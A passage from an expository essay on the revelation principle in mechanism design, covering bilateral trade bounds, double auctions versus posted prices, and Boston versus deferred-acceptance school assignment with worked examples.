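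In the truthful counterpart, the designer draws a separate bid for each bidder who reports 1. If both do, the higher bid wins and sets the price. A bidder with a value of 1 who reports 0 wins only a coin toss against a rival with a value of 0, for an expected utility of 1/4. Reporting truthfully still gives her 1/2. As Conitzer notes, the truthful mechanism may thus need to randomize even when the original did not. A designer who may not randomize cannot always reproduce such an equilibrium.

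### Has the lying only moved inside the mechanism?

In a sense, the designer now lies on the players' behalf. In his Nobel lecture, Myerson describes the truthful counterpart as returning "the results of simulated lying". Ana honestly reports 0.8, and the designer enters 0.4, as she would have done herself. A sceptic may see this as a bookkeeping trick.

But this is also why the players gain nothing from lying themselves. The same number reaches the same rule whether Ana or the designer halves her value. Myerson argues similarly that if a player could gain by lying to the designer, she could also have gained in the old mechanism by lying to herself, that is, by acting on a type she did not have. In equilibrium she cannot gain this way, because she has already chosen the best message for her true type.

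Restating the rule as "the highest report wins and pays half" also removes the "lie". This is an ordinary pricing rule, under which a winner who reports 0.8 pays 0.4.

A commenter on badger's post said that the principle seemed to switch between "trivially obvious" and "absurdly impossible". The proof is little more than a substitution, but the conclusion is powerful because it covers every mechanism, including those nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who claims that a manipulable mechanism does better must therefore identify something the players can do for themselves that the designer cannot do for them, or some other step of the construction that fails.

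### What each step assumes

1. **Both mechanisms use the same equilibrium concept.** Each proof keeps the kind of equilibrium it starts from. A manipulable mechanism in Bayes-Nash equilibrium may outperform every mechanism that is truthful in dominant strategies. Nor does the argument cover every concept of equilibrium. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with players who guard against the worst case, in which no truthful direct mechanism can do what a certain indirect one does.

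2. **The players play the chosen equilibrium.** The construction starts from one equilibrium of the old mechanism and ends with the honest one in the counterpart. Either mechanism may have others with lower welfare. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in every setting only for a designer who judges each mechanism by her favourite equilibrium.

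3. **The designer knows the prior.** To halve the reports, she must know that the equilibrium bid is half the value, and this depends on how the values are distributed. The first-price rule itself mentions no distribution. As Feng and Hartline point out, the counterpart has the prior built into it, so a single manipulable mechanism may do better than any truthful one across many priors. Dominant strategies do not depend on the prior, so a dominant-strategy counterpart does not need it.

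4. **Every report is possible and free.** The proof compares *A*(*t*) with *A*(*t*′), so it assumes that Ana could have sent *A*(*t*′) in the old mechanism and that her utility depends on the outcome and not on the message itself. The comparison can fail if she would have to forge evidence or if lying troubles her conscience.

5. **A single designer commits to the rule.** Ana reports 0.8 because she trusts the designer to charge her 0.4. A seller who could change the rule after reading her report might ask for 0.79, and she would then no longer want to be honest. The construction also assumes that no other designer is offering the same players a mechanism of their own, since the players' reports might then depend on that offer too.

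6. **Computation and communication have no limits.** The designer must find the equilibrium and work out each player's message, and each player must report her whole type. In an auction of many items, a type may contain a value for every possible bundle, while the old mechanism asked for only a few bids.

7. **The players optimise.** Both proofs begin from the fact that the old strategies were best responses. If two bidders with uniform values each bid 90 per cent of their value out of habit, a designer who copied this habit would charge the winner 90 per cent of her report. Against an honest Ben, Ana would then do best to report only five-ninths of her value, and the new mechanism would be manipulable too.

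## Calculating the highest welfare any mechanism can reach

Knowing the highest welfare that any mechanism can reach helps us judge a claim about one manipulable mechanism. The revelation principle lets us find this maximum by searching only the truthful direct mechanisms. No manipulable mechanism that faces the same constraints can exceed it in equilibrium.

Economists call this maximum the *second best*. The *first best* is the welfare a designer could reach if she knew everyone's type.

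### The problem as a linear program

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a finite number of possible types, independent of each other. For each pair of reports, the designer chooses a probability for every outcome and a payment from each player. Write *p*(*o* | *r*, *w*) for the probability of outcome *o* when Ana reports *r* and Ben reports *w*, and *x*(*r*, *w*) for Ana's payment. The outcome is worth *u*(*o*, *t*) to Ana when her type is *t*, and Ben has type *w* with probability *f*(*w*). If Ben is honest, Ana's expected utility from reporting *r* is

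*U*(*r*; *t*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *f*(*w*) [Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *p*(*o* | *r*, *w*) *u*(*o*, *t*) − *x*(*r*, *w*)].

The designer maximises expected welfare subject to the following constraints, the first two of which apply to Ben as well.

- Truthfulness: *U*(*t*; *t*) ≥ *U*(*r*; *t*) for every type *t* and every false report *r*.
- Participation: *U*(*t*; *t*) ≥ 0 for every type *t*, where 0 is Ana's utility if she stays out.
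- Budget: for each pair of reports, the payments cover the cost of whatever the designer provides.

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1 for each pair of reports.

The only unknowns are the probabilities and the payments, and the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of them with known weights. This makes the problem a *linear program*, which standard software can solve. A search over all mechanisms would not have this form, because the players' strategies would also be unknown and would change with the rule. If the designer may not randomise, every probability must be 0 or 1, and Conitzer shows that the problem is then NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method stays fast on large cases.

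With ten types each, Ana and Ben have 180 truthfulness constraints. If honesty must be a dominant strategy, each constraint must hold for every report the other player might make, which raises the number to 1,800.

Conitzer used his solver to design a mechanism for two people deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 6. The first values it at 1 with probability 0.4 and at 10 otherwise. The second values it at 2 with probability 0.6 and at 11 otherwise. The bridge is worth building unless both values are low, so first-best expected welfare is 6.72. Under the best mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy, they build it only two-thirds of the time when the first person's value is low and the second's is high, which reduces expected welfare to 6.40.

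Suppose they always built the bridge in that case. The first person would pay at most 1 when her value was low, so when both values were high she could pretend hers was low and still get the bridge for at most 1. The second person could get it for at most 2 in the same way. The designer could then collect at most 3 towards the cost of 6, so they cannot always build it. When honesty only had to be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the solver found a mechanism that reaches the full 6.72, because each person's payments then have to discourage lying only on average.

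### When someone outside can cover a deficit

The budget constraint makes these problems hard. Without it, a designer can reach the first best with *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments*. In the most common version, she chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each player the amount by which their presence reduces the total value to the others. When a single item is for sale, this is the second-price auction. If Ana bids 0.8 and Ben bids 0.5, Ana wins and pays 0.5, because Ben would have won without her.

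Ana's utility under these payments is

(her value for the chosen outcome) + (the others' reported value for it) − (the highest total the others could have had without her).

Ana's report does not affect the last term. If she is honest, the designer chooses the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms, which is what she wants. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy.

In the nine-voter election, this rule elects B, with a total value of 6.8. B would still win if any one voter stayed away, so nobody pays. An A supporter could exaggerate until A won, but she would then owe 3.3 for an improvement worth 0.5 to her. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to this rule, because it assumes that voters may have any preferences over the results. Here each voter's utility is her value for the winner minus her payment, so a large enough charge always deters her.

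When this formula for utility holds and someone outside the group can absorb deficits and surpluses, a truthful mechanism reaches the first best, so no manipulable mechanism can achieve higher welfare.

Jack and Jill's shared room illustrates the problem when nobody can cover a deficit. badger considers a rule under which they paint if their reports total at least $300, and each then pays $300 minus the other's report. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy. If each values the painting at $180, they paint, as they should, but each pays only $120, leaving them $60 short of the $300 cost. Charging each of them $150 more in every case removes the shortfall, but they then pay $300 in total even when the room stays unpainted, and they would do better not to take part.

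### Trade between a buyer and a seller

The same difficulty arises in the simplest kind of trade, where Ben already owns the item and Ana wants to buy it. Ana's value *v* and Ben's value *c* are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A trade raises welfare by *v* − *c*, since Ana gains *v* and Ben loses *c*.

In the first best, Ana and Ben trade whenever *v* is above *c*. This happens half the time, and the gap between *v* and *c* then averages 1/3, so the expected gain over no trade is 1/6. With Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, Ana would pay *c* and Ben would receive *v* whenever they trade. Somebody else would have to pay the difference, which has an expected value of 1/6.

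Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no mechanism reaches the first best without a subsidy if both traders are free to refuse, because private information guarantees each trader a certain amount of utility. If Ana's value for the item rises slightly, she can keep reporting the old value and gain the difference each time she gets the item. So in a truthful mechanism, her expected utility must grow with her value at a rate equal to her chance of trading.

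In the first best, that chance is *v*, since Ben's cost is below *v* with probability *v*. Ana will take part only if she expects at least zero utility when *v* = 0, so at value *v* she must expect at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over her possible values. By symmetry, Ben must also expect at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so the smallest subsidy that would make the first best possible is 1/6.

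The participation constraint is essential here. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet with mechanisms that reach the first best without a subsidy, though some people would rather not take part in them. In this example, Ana could pay Ben

1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2

whether or not they trade, with trade whenever the reported *v* exceeds the reported *c*. If Ben is honest and Ana reports *r*, she expects *vr* − *r*²/2 − 1/12, which is highest at *r* = *v*. Ben has the same incentive to be honest, and the budget balances exactly. But an honest Ana expects *v*²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if her value is below about 0.41, and she would then refuse to join.

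Ownership matters for the same reason. If Ana and Ben each owned half the item, they could let whoever reported the higher value buy the other's half for a third of the higher report. A player with value *v* who reported *r* would then expect 1/6 + *rv* − *r*²/2. Reporting honestly is again best and gives 1/6 + *v*²/2, always more than the *v*/2 from keeping half. Neither player knows in advance whether they will buy or sell, so neither can be sure whether to exaggerate or understate.

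The theorem also requires that the seller's cost and the buyer's value can each fall anywhere within a range, and that the two ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, with no subsidy.

### The second best is 9/64

We can now calculate how much Ana and Ben could gain without a subsidy. Let *p* be the probability of trade for a given *v* and *c*, and let E denote the average over *v* and *c*.

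A chance of trading at value *v* raises the utility that Ana must get at every higher value, and a fraction 1 − *v* of her possible values are higher. On average, then, she must get at least E[(1 − *v*)*p*]. A chance of trading at cost *c* likewise raises what Ben must get at every lower cost, so he needs at least E[*cp*]. The gains from trade have to cover both amounts:

E[(*v* − *c*)*p*] ≥ E[(1 − *v* + *c*)*p*].

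Rearranging and dividing by 2 gives

E[(*v* − *c* − 1/2)*p*] ≥ 0.

The average gap among the trades that take place must therefore be at least 1/2. The first-best average is only 1/3, so Ana and Ben have to give up some trades with small gaps.

Since the left side of the last inequality cannot be negative, adding it to the expected gain cannot make the gain smaller:

E[(*v* − *c*)*p*] ≤ E[(*v* − *c*)*p*] + E[(*v* − *c* − 1/2)*p*] = 2E[(*v* − *c* − 1/4)*p*].

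The right side is highest if they trade exactly when the gap is at least 1/4. That happens with probability 9/32, and the average gap is then 1/2. The upper limit is therefore 2 × 9/32 × 1/4 = 9/64. This rule yields an expected gain of 9/32 × 1/2, which is also 9/64, so it is optimal if some set of payments makes it truthful and acceptable to both. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that such payments exist, using the same approach for a wide class of priors.

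This limit applies to every form of bargaining that Ana and Ben may refuse to join, however many offers and counter-offers it allows. Each one loses at least about 16 per cent of the first-best gain.

### A double auction in which both sides misreport

One mechanism that reaches 9/64, the *split-the-difference double auction*, is manipulable. Ana submits a bid and Ben submits an asking price at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed this rule in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*.

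If both were honest, they would make every worthwhile trade and gain 1/6. But Ana can lower the price by bidding less than her value, and Ben can raise it by asking for more than his cost. We can find an equilibrium by assuming that each offer is a straight-line function of the trader's value or cost.

Ben's asking prices are then spread evenly over some range. Let *L* be the lowest and *k* the width of the range. If Ana bids *b*, she trades with every asking price between *L* and *b*, and the average price she pays is 3*b*/4 + *L*/4. Her expected utility is

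(*b* − *L*)(*v* − 3*b*/4 − *L*/4)/*k*.

The derivative with respect to *b* is (*v* − 3*b*/2 + *L*/2)/*k*, so her best bid is 2*v*/3 + *L*/3.

Now let *H* be Ana's highest bid. The same calculation for Ben gives a best asking price of 2*c*/3 + *H*/3. His lowest asking price, at *c* = 0, is *L* = *H*/3. Her highest bid, at *v* = 1, is *H* = 2/3 + *L*/3. Solving these two equations gives *L* = 1/4 and *H* = 3/4, so the equilibrium offers are:

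- Ana bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12.
- Ben asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

If Ana's value is 0.9 and Ben's cost is 0.3, she bids about 0.68, he asks for 0.45, and they trade at about 0.57. If her value is 0.6 and his cost is 0.4, she bids about 0.48 and he asks for about 0.52, so they miss a trade that honest offers would have produced. Under the formula, Ana bids above her value when it is below 1/4, but this has no effect because such a bid is always below Ben's lowest asking price.

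They trade when 2*v*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*c*/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4. This is the second-best rule, so the auction gains exactly 9/64. In its truthful counterpart, the traders report *v* and *c* and trade at a price of (*v* + *c* + 1/2)/3 if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, which also gains 9/64. The double auction, with misreporting, therefore does as well as the best truthful mechanism, but no better. The auction has other equilibria, including one with no trade at all, but none of them can exceed 9/64 either.

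The painting problem has the same structure, with $300 minus Jill's value in place of Ben's cost. Painting only when the values total at least $375 corresponds to requiring a gap of 1/4. As badger notes, this is the best the housemates can do.

### The double auction beats every posted price

The truthful counterpart of the double auction is truthful only in the Bayes-Nash sense. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that if honesty must be a dominant strategy and the budget must balance, the designer is essentially limited to a *posted price*. The designer announces a price in advance, and trade takes place only if both sides accept it.

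The main idea is easiest to see without random outcomes. When Ana trades, the price she pays cannot depend on her own report, or she would choose the report that lowered it. Likewise, the price Ben receives cannot depend on his report. If the budget balances, Ana pays exactly what Ben receives, so the price cannot depend on either report. The designer may also draw the price at random before the traders report, but the average welfare over several prices is never higher than the welfare at the best one.

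At a price of *q*, Ana accepts with probability 1 − *q* and Ben with probability *q*. When both accept, her value averages (1 + *q*)/2 and his cost averages *q*/2, so her value exceeds his cost by 1/2 on average, whatever the price. The expected gain is *q*(1 − *q*)/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/8 at *q* = 1/2.

| | Chance of trade | Average gap when they trade | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
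| First best | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Double auction in its linear equilibrium | 9/32 | 1/2 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Truthful counterpart of the double auction | 9/32 | 1/2 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 |

The manipulable double auction produces gains from trade one-eighth larger than those of the best mechanism that balances its budget and makes honesty a dominant strategy. That mechanism, a posted price of 1/2, prevents a trade between a buyer who values the item at 0.95 and a seller with a cost of 0.55, though the trade would create a gain of 0.4. It allows a trade between a buyer at 0.52 and a seller at 0.49, which creates a gain of only 0.03. The double auction allows the first trade and prevents the second.

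This result is consistent with the revelation principle because the traders' offers in the double auction are not dominant strategies. The auction therefore outperforms "truthful mechanisms" only if that term is limited to mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy and excludes those that are truthful only in the Bayes-Nash sense.

The comparison also depends on the budget rule. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) presents a mechanism that yields more expected gains from trade than any posted price by allowing a surplus. *Optimal private good allocation* (Drexl and Kleiner, 2015) proves that if outcomes cannot be random, posted prices are still optimal among dominant-strategy mechanisms with no deficit, including those with a surplus, as long as any money the traders lose counts as lost welfare. In Ana and Ben's case, the 9/64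 limit also covers mechanisms with a surplus, since a surplus leaves less for the traders.

### Other priors

How much a designer loses by using a posted price depends on the prior. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, proved that when buyers' and sellers' values come from the same distribution, the best posted price is the mean of that distribution and always achieves at least half the first-best gain. It achieves three-quarters when the distribution is uniform. They consider the further improvement from the second-best mechanism small, given that traders need correct beliefs about each other to play it.

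The second best can also fall well short of the first best. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the second best is always at least half the first best when the two values are independent, even if they come from different distributions. No higher fraction is guaranteed, because for some priors every mechanism loses almost half of the possible gain. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed fraction lay between 0.317 and 0.736.

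For a particular prior, the linear program can calculate the highest welfare any mechanism can reach. Liu and colleagues show how to replace a continuous range of values with a finite grid, rounding the buyer's value down and the seller's cost up. Any mechanism that satisfies the constraints on the grid also works for the original values, with at least as much gain, and a fine enough grid captures almost all of the first-best gain.

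## Checking which kind of truthfulness is being compared

For a mechanism in Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the revelation principle guarantees only a counterpart that is truthful in the Bayes-Nash sense. Many claims that manipulable mechanisms achieve higher welfare come from comparing them only with mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy. For example, the double auction gained 9/64, while the best posted price gained 1/8. Several of these claims are about assigning children to schools.

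### Two ways to assign school places

In *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962, each student submits a ranking of schools and applies first to the one at the top. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Students may have priority because they live nearby or have a sibling at the school, and a lottery breaks ties. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, which compares them with the students it has kept and may reject some of those instead. The assignment becomes final when there are no more rejections.

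The *Boston mechanism* works in the same way, except that every acceptance is final at once. A student who misses her first choice may find that her second choice has already filled up with students who ranked it first, so she may do better by not ranking a very popular school first. Under deferred acceptance she avoids this risk, because her second choice will still consider her on equal terms if her first choice rejects her. Honesty is a dominant strategy for students, which makes deferred acceptance *strategy-proof*. The Boston School Committee voted in July 2005 to switch to deferred acceptance, and Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) presented the empirical case for the change.

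### An example in which the Boston mechanism does better

Four years later, Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, warned against rejecting the old mechanism too quickly. In their main example, three students rank three schools in the same order. Each school has one seat and gives nobody priority. Two of the students strongly prefer the first school, valuing the schools at 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The third has a milder preference, with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The students know one another's values.

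Under deferred acceptance, all three students submit the same ranking, and the lottery gives each a one-third chance at each school. Strong and mild students both have an expected utility of 1/3, so total welfare is 1.

Under the Boston mechanism, the mild student ranks the second school first and certainly gets it. The strong students rank honestly and have equal chances at the first school, and the loser goes to the third. All three students now expect 0.4, and total welfare is 1.2. Nobody can gain by changing her ranking. The mild student would fall back to 1/3 if she ranked honestly, and a strong student who copied her would expect only 0.1. The highest total any assignment can reach is 1.2, which requires sending a strong student to the first school and the mild student to the second.

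Deferred acceptance cannot favor the students who care most about the first school, because it uses only the students' rankings, which are identical. Under the Boston mechanism, a student who ranks the first school at the top gives up her best chance at the second, so only those who care enough about the first school will do this.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda also prove a general result for students who know their own values and the prior but not other students' values. If all students rank the schools in the same order and the schools have no priorities, every type of student does at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance. This holds in any equilibrium in which students with the same values use the same strategy.

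In equilibrium, a student cannot be worse off than under deferred acceptance, because she could ignore her own values, draw a type at random from the prior and submit the ranking that type submits in equilibrium. Her chances at each school would then equal the average student's, which depend only on the number of seats and are the same as her chances under deferred acceptance. Her equilibrium ranking must be at least as good for her as this random one.

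Both assumptions matter here. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda cite Ergin and Sönmez (2006), who showed that no equilibrium of the Boston mechanism is better for students than deferred acceptance when schools rank all students strictly and students know everything about each other. Real school districts lie in between, with a few broad priority groups and preferences that are similar but not identical.

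### The truthful counterpart of the Boston mechanism

The designer builds the counterpart by asking each student whether her preference is strong or mild. The designer then submits a ranking for each student, with the first school at the top if she reports a strong preference and the second school at the top if she reports a mild one, and runs the Boston mechanism. A student's expected utility depends on what the other two students report.

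| The other two report | Strong student, honest | Strong student, lying | Mild student, honest | Mild student, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| One strong, one mild | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both mild | 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.6 |

In the original example, each strong student faces one strong and one mild student, and the mild student faces two strong ones. Honesty is best for all three, so the counterpart is truthful and gives everyone 0.4, as the revelation principle requires.

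But honesty is not a dominant strategy for a mild student. If the other two also report mild preferences, all three compete for the second school and her expected payoff is 1/3. If she claimed a strong preference instead, she would be the only applicant for the first school and get 0.6. She also gains by lying when she faces one strong and one mild student, because lying gives her an even chance at the first school instead of the second.

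When the students do not know one another's values, everything depends on how common strong preferences are. Suppose each student is strong with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the others are honest, a mild student's expected gain from honesty rather than lying is

*p*²/15 − *p*(1 − *p*)/5 − 4(1 − *p*)²/15 = (5*p* − 4)/15.

Honesty is therefore a Bayes-Nash equilibrium only if *p* is at least 0.8. At *p* = 0.9, a strong student has an expected utility of 0.35 and a mild one about 0.36, both higher than the 1/3 from deferred acceptance. At *p* = 0.5, mild students in the original mechanism randomise, ranking the second school first 40 per cent of the time, so the counterpart must randomise for them. A strong student's expected utility is then about 0.37, while a mild one's is 1/3, the same as under deferred acceptance.

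The weaker kind of equilibrium does not explain the whole gain, because other mechanisms besides deferred acceptance also make honesty a dominant strategy. If the designer knows that only these two types are possible, she can make honesty dominant in the counterpart by changing the outcome when one student reports a strong preference and two report mild ones. The two mild students toss a coin for the second school. The strong student gets the first school with probability 5/9, and otherwise the mild student who lost the toss gets it.

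A mild student who faces two other mild students and pretends to be strong now expects 5/9 × 0.6 = 1/3, the same as she gets from honesty. If she faces one strong and one mild student, honesty gives her 1/2 × 0.4 + 2/9 × 0.6 = 1/3, more than the 0.3 from lying. Strong students still do best by being honest in every case, so honesty is dominant for everyone. With two strong students and one mild one, the outcome is the same as before and each expects 0.4.

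At *p* = 0.9, average total welfare is 1 under deferred acceptance, about 1.052 under the repaired mechanism and 1.054 under the Boston mechanism. Nearly all of the improvement comes from asking students how strongly they feel, and very little from giving up dominant strategies. The repaired mechanism does this well only because there are just two types. With a wider range of values, some loss is unavoidable. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda cite a 1990 theorem by Lin Zhou that, in general, no mechanism treating students symmetrically can be both strategy-proof and fully efficient in this sense.

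### Do students find the equilibrium?

The Boston mechanism's 0.4 also depends on the mild student knowing what to do. Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, tested whether people do. They put Stanford undergraduates in groups of five and paid each student according to the school they got. Seven groups used the Boston mechanism and four used deferred acceptance, for 15 periods in each of two settings.

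In the first setting, three "Top" students had priority at every school over two "Average" students. All five preferred Gold (100 points) to Silver (67) and Silver to Bronze (25). Gold had two seats and the others one each, so one student got nothing.

In equilibrium under the Boston mechanism, both kinds of student lie. Average students have no chance at Gold, so they should rank Silver first. Silver then fills up in the first round. Top students should therefore rank Bronze second, because one who misses Gold and applies to Silver next may find that an Average student has already taken Bronze.

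The Average students learned to avoid Gold almost immediately, and in the last five periods they ranked honestly only 1.4 per cent of the time. The Top students did much worse. They ranked Gold first and Bronze second in 27 per cent of cases and ranked honestly in 66 per cent. No group had all five members play their equilibrium strategies in any of the 105 periods.

Any given school was worth the same number of points to every student, so the total was 292 points no matter who got the four seats. This part of the experiment therefore measures whether people find the equilibrium, not how much welfare they lose by missing it. The results still weaken an argument like the one about the strong and mild students, where the gain depends on the right student making the right false report.

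The second setting had four schools with one seat each, and the computer drew every student's ranking and every school's priorities at random. No school was predictably more popular than another, so honesty was a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the Boston mechanism. Students ranked schools honestly 58 per cent of the time under the Boston mechanism and 66 per cent under deferred acceptance, a difference that was not statistically significant. Significantly more students got their true first choice under the Boston mechanism.

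If all students reported their preferences truthfully, 61 per cent would get their first choice under the Boston mechanism. Under deferred acceptance, 33 per cent would do so with a separate lottery at each school, as in the experiment, and 50 per cent with a single lottery for all schools. With the experiment's payoffs of 110, 90, 67 and 25 points, students would earn an average of about 82, 69 and 77 points respectively.

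A smaller example from Featherstone and Niederle shows where this advantage comes from. Three students compete for one seat at an art school and one at a science school, and a lottery decides priority. Each student is equally likely to be an artist, who prefers the art school, or a scientist, who prefers the science school. Suppose two artists come first in the lottery and a scientist comes last. Deferred acceptance gives the second artist the science seat and leaves the scientist without a seat, while the Boston mechanism gives the scientist the science seat, her first choice, and leaves the second artist without one.

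A student values her first choice at 1, her second choice at *x*, and no school at 0. Averaged over the other students' types and the lottery, her expected value from reporting honestly is 1/2 + *x*/6 under deferred acceptance and 7/12 + *x*/12 under the Boston mechanism. The Boston value is higher for any *x* below 1. Misreporting under the Boston mechanism gives her an expected value of only 1/12 + 7*x*/12.

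In this example, the Boston mechanism is truthful in the Bayes-Nash sense, and it outperforms a mechanism that has to keep honesty optimal under every prior. But the honest equilibrium is fragile. If nine students in ten are scientists, a scientist who values the art school at more than about 0.58 does better by posing as an artist. Featherstone and Niederle show how to restore honesty by using the Boston outcome only some of the time and the deferred-acceptance outcome otherwise, but the designer must then know how common scientists are.

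### What strategy-proofness costs in New York

Deferred acceptance can leave two students with places they would both prefer to swap. Suppose three schools have one seat each. Ana ranks them 2, 1, 3, while Ben and Cleo both rank them 1, 2, 3. School 1 has no priorities, so a lottery ranks the students, putting Ana first, Cleo second and Ben third. School 2 gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo, and school 3 to Cleo, then Ana, then Ben. Deferred acceptance assigns Ana to school 1, Ben to school 2 and Cleo to school 3. Ana and Ben would both prefer to swap, and Cleo ranks above Ben at school 1 only because of the lottery.

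If a designer adds a rule that carries out such swaps, a student can gain by misreporting. Suppose Ana's true ranking is now 2, 3, 1. If she reports it, she gets school 3, Ben gets school 2 and Cleo gets school 1, and no swap can help anyone without hurting someone else. If she instead reports 2, 1, 3, moving her least favorite school up to second, deferred acceptance gives her school 1, which the rule then trades to Ben for school 2. Cleo drops from her first choice to her last.

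This example comes from *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (2009) by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, who had helped New York City redesign its high school admissions. They prove that, whatever lottery deferred acceptance uses to break ties, no strategy-proof mechanism can serve some students better than deferred acceptance does without ever making any student worse off.

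They then measured how many such improvements were possible in New York. Using the rankings that eighth-graders submitted in 2006–07, they ran deferred acceptance with 250 different lotteries and looked for swaps that respected the schools' priorities. On average, about 1,500 students, or 1.9 per cent, could move to a school they preferred without making anyone worse off. A further 4,300 could have moved up if priorities were ignored. In Boston's elementary schools, swaps that respected priorities would have helped an average of only 6.5 students out of roughly 2,900.

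The New York calculation takes the rankings that students submitted when honesty was safe and feeds them into a mechanism that would reward some of them for lying. Students would get the full gain from that mechanism only if they kept reporting the same preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth say that nobody yet knew what students would submit to such a mechanism or what their welfare would then be. Parents can easily see which schools are popular, so a mechanism that rewards people for claiming to want popular schools may be manipulable in practice too.

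The estimate is therefore a comparison with honest play of a manipulable mechanism, like honest plurality in the nine-voter election. A claim about equilibrium would require calculating an equilibrium of the mechanism with swaps. Welfare there could be higher or lower than under deferred acceptance.

### When both kinds of truthfulness give the same welfare

In some settings, the designer loses nothing by requiring truthfulness to be a dominant strategy. For example, Ana, whose value is 0.8, has an expected gain of 0.32 in the second-price auction, the same as in the first-price auction and its truthful counterpart.

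When each player's type is a single number and the mechanism can use payments, as in a standard auction with independent values, any mechanism that is truthful in the Bayes-Nash sense can be matched by one in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Every type of every player has the same expected utility in both mechanisms, so the players' expected welfare is also the same, although the outcomes for particular combinations of types may differ. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) attributes this general result to Manelli and Vincent (2010) and Gershkov and colleagues (2013).

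The double auction seems to contradict this, since each trader's type is a single number, but the posted price fell behind only because the earlier comparison required the budget to balance exactly in every trade. Suppose Ana and Ben trade whenever their reports satisfy *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4, with Ana paying *c* + 1/4 and Ben receiving *v* − 1/4. Neither trader's report affects their own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy, and the gain is again 9/64. Ben receives more than Ana pays if the gap between their values is above 1/2, and less if it is below. The average gap among trades is 1/2, so the budget balances on average but not in each trade.

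The result does not cover school choice, because schools do not charge for places and a student's type usually contains a separate value for each school. Pan and colleagues describe another exception in auctions where one person can bid under several names. If the seller must always sell and treat bidders alike, the second-price auction is the only mechanism that makes honest bidding a dominant strategy and leaves bidders nothing to gain from false names. Under the Bayes-Nash standard, other mechanisms also qualify, and some give the bidders higher expected utility. Only the bidders gain, because the second-price auction already gives the item to whoever values it most.

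### Large markets

A mechanism with many participants can also come close to making honesty a dominant strategy. In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2011) call a mechanism *strategy-proof in the large* if honesty is as good as any lie in the limit as the number of participants grows, when the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution. This must hold for every distribution that gives each possible report a positive probability. The standard is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness, because it requires honesty to be best only on average over the others' reports, and only in large markets. But it is stronger than Bayes-Nash truthfulness, which requires honesty to be best under only one distribution.

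Deferred acceptance meets the standard, but the Boston mechanism does not. In a large city, a single student cannot affect how popular a school is, but under the Boston mechanism she can still gain by finding out which schools are popular and adjusting her ranking.

Azevedo and Budish prove that a designer can convert many Bayes-Nash mechanisms into ones that are strategy-proof in the large, with approximately the same outcomes. The original mechanism must have an equilibrium for every prior with independent types, and these equilibria must change continuously with the prior. The truthful counterpart estimates the prior from the frequency of each reported type, then plays the equilibrium for that prior on everyone's behalf.

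They apply this construction to the Boston mechanism, which the strong and mild students can illustrate. Suppose each of the three schools has seats for a third of a large city's students. If two-thirds of the students are strong, the designer puts the first school at the top of their rankings and the second school at the top of the others', and everyone's expected utility is 0.4. If all students are mild, the designer puts the second school at the top for a random 40 per cent of them and the first school at the top for the rest. Both rankings then give a mild student an expected utility of 1/3, so she gains nothing by pretending to be strong. In the original counterpart, which always put the second school at the top for mild students, the same lie would have raised her utility from 1/3 to 0.6.

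The Boston mechanism's welfare gains are therefore not a reason to make parents in a large school district strategise. Wharton, the business school, adopted a course-allocation mechanism of this approximately truthful kind in 2013. It told students in its training slides that, as one of 1,600, they could not influence course prices and should report their true preferences.

Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, study a different compromise that also works for small groups. They measure manipulability by the most that any player could gain by lying, on a scale where moving from one's last choice to one's first is worth 1. For a given limit on this gain, they find the mechanism that comes closest to achieving another goal, such as electing the candidate with the most first places. They prove that relaxing strategy-proofness has diminishing returns, so the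 first small relaxation brings the largest improvement for its size. They measure performance assuming that people report honestly, so the improvement occurs only if small gains do not tempt people to lie.

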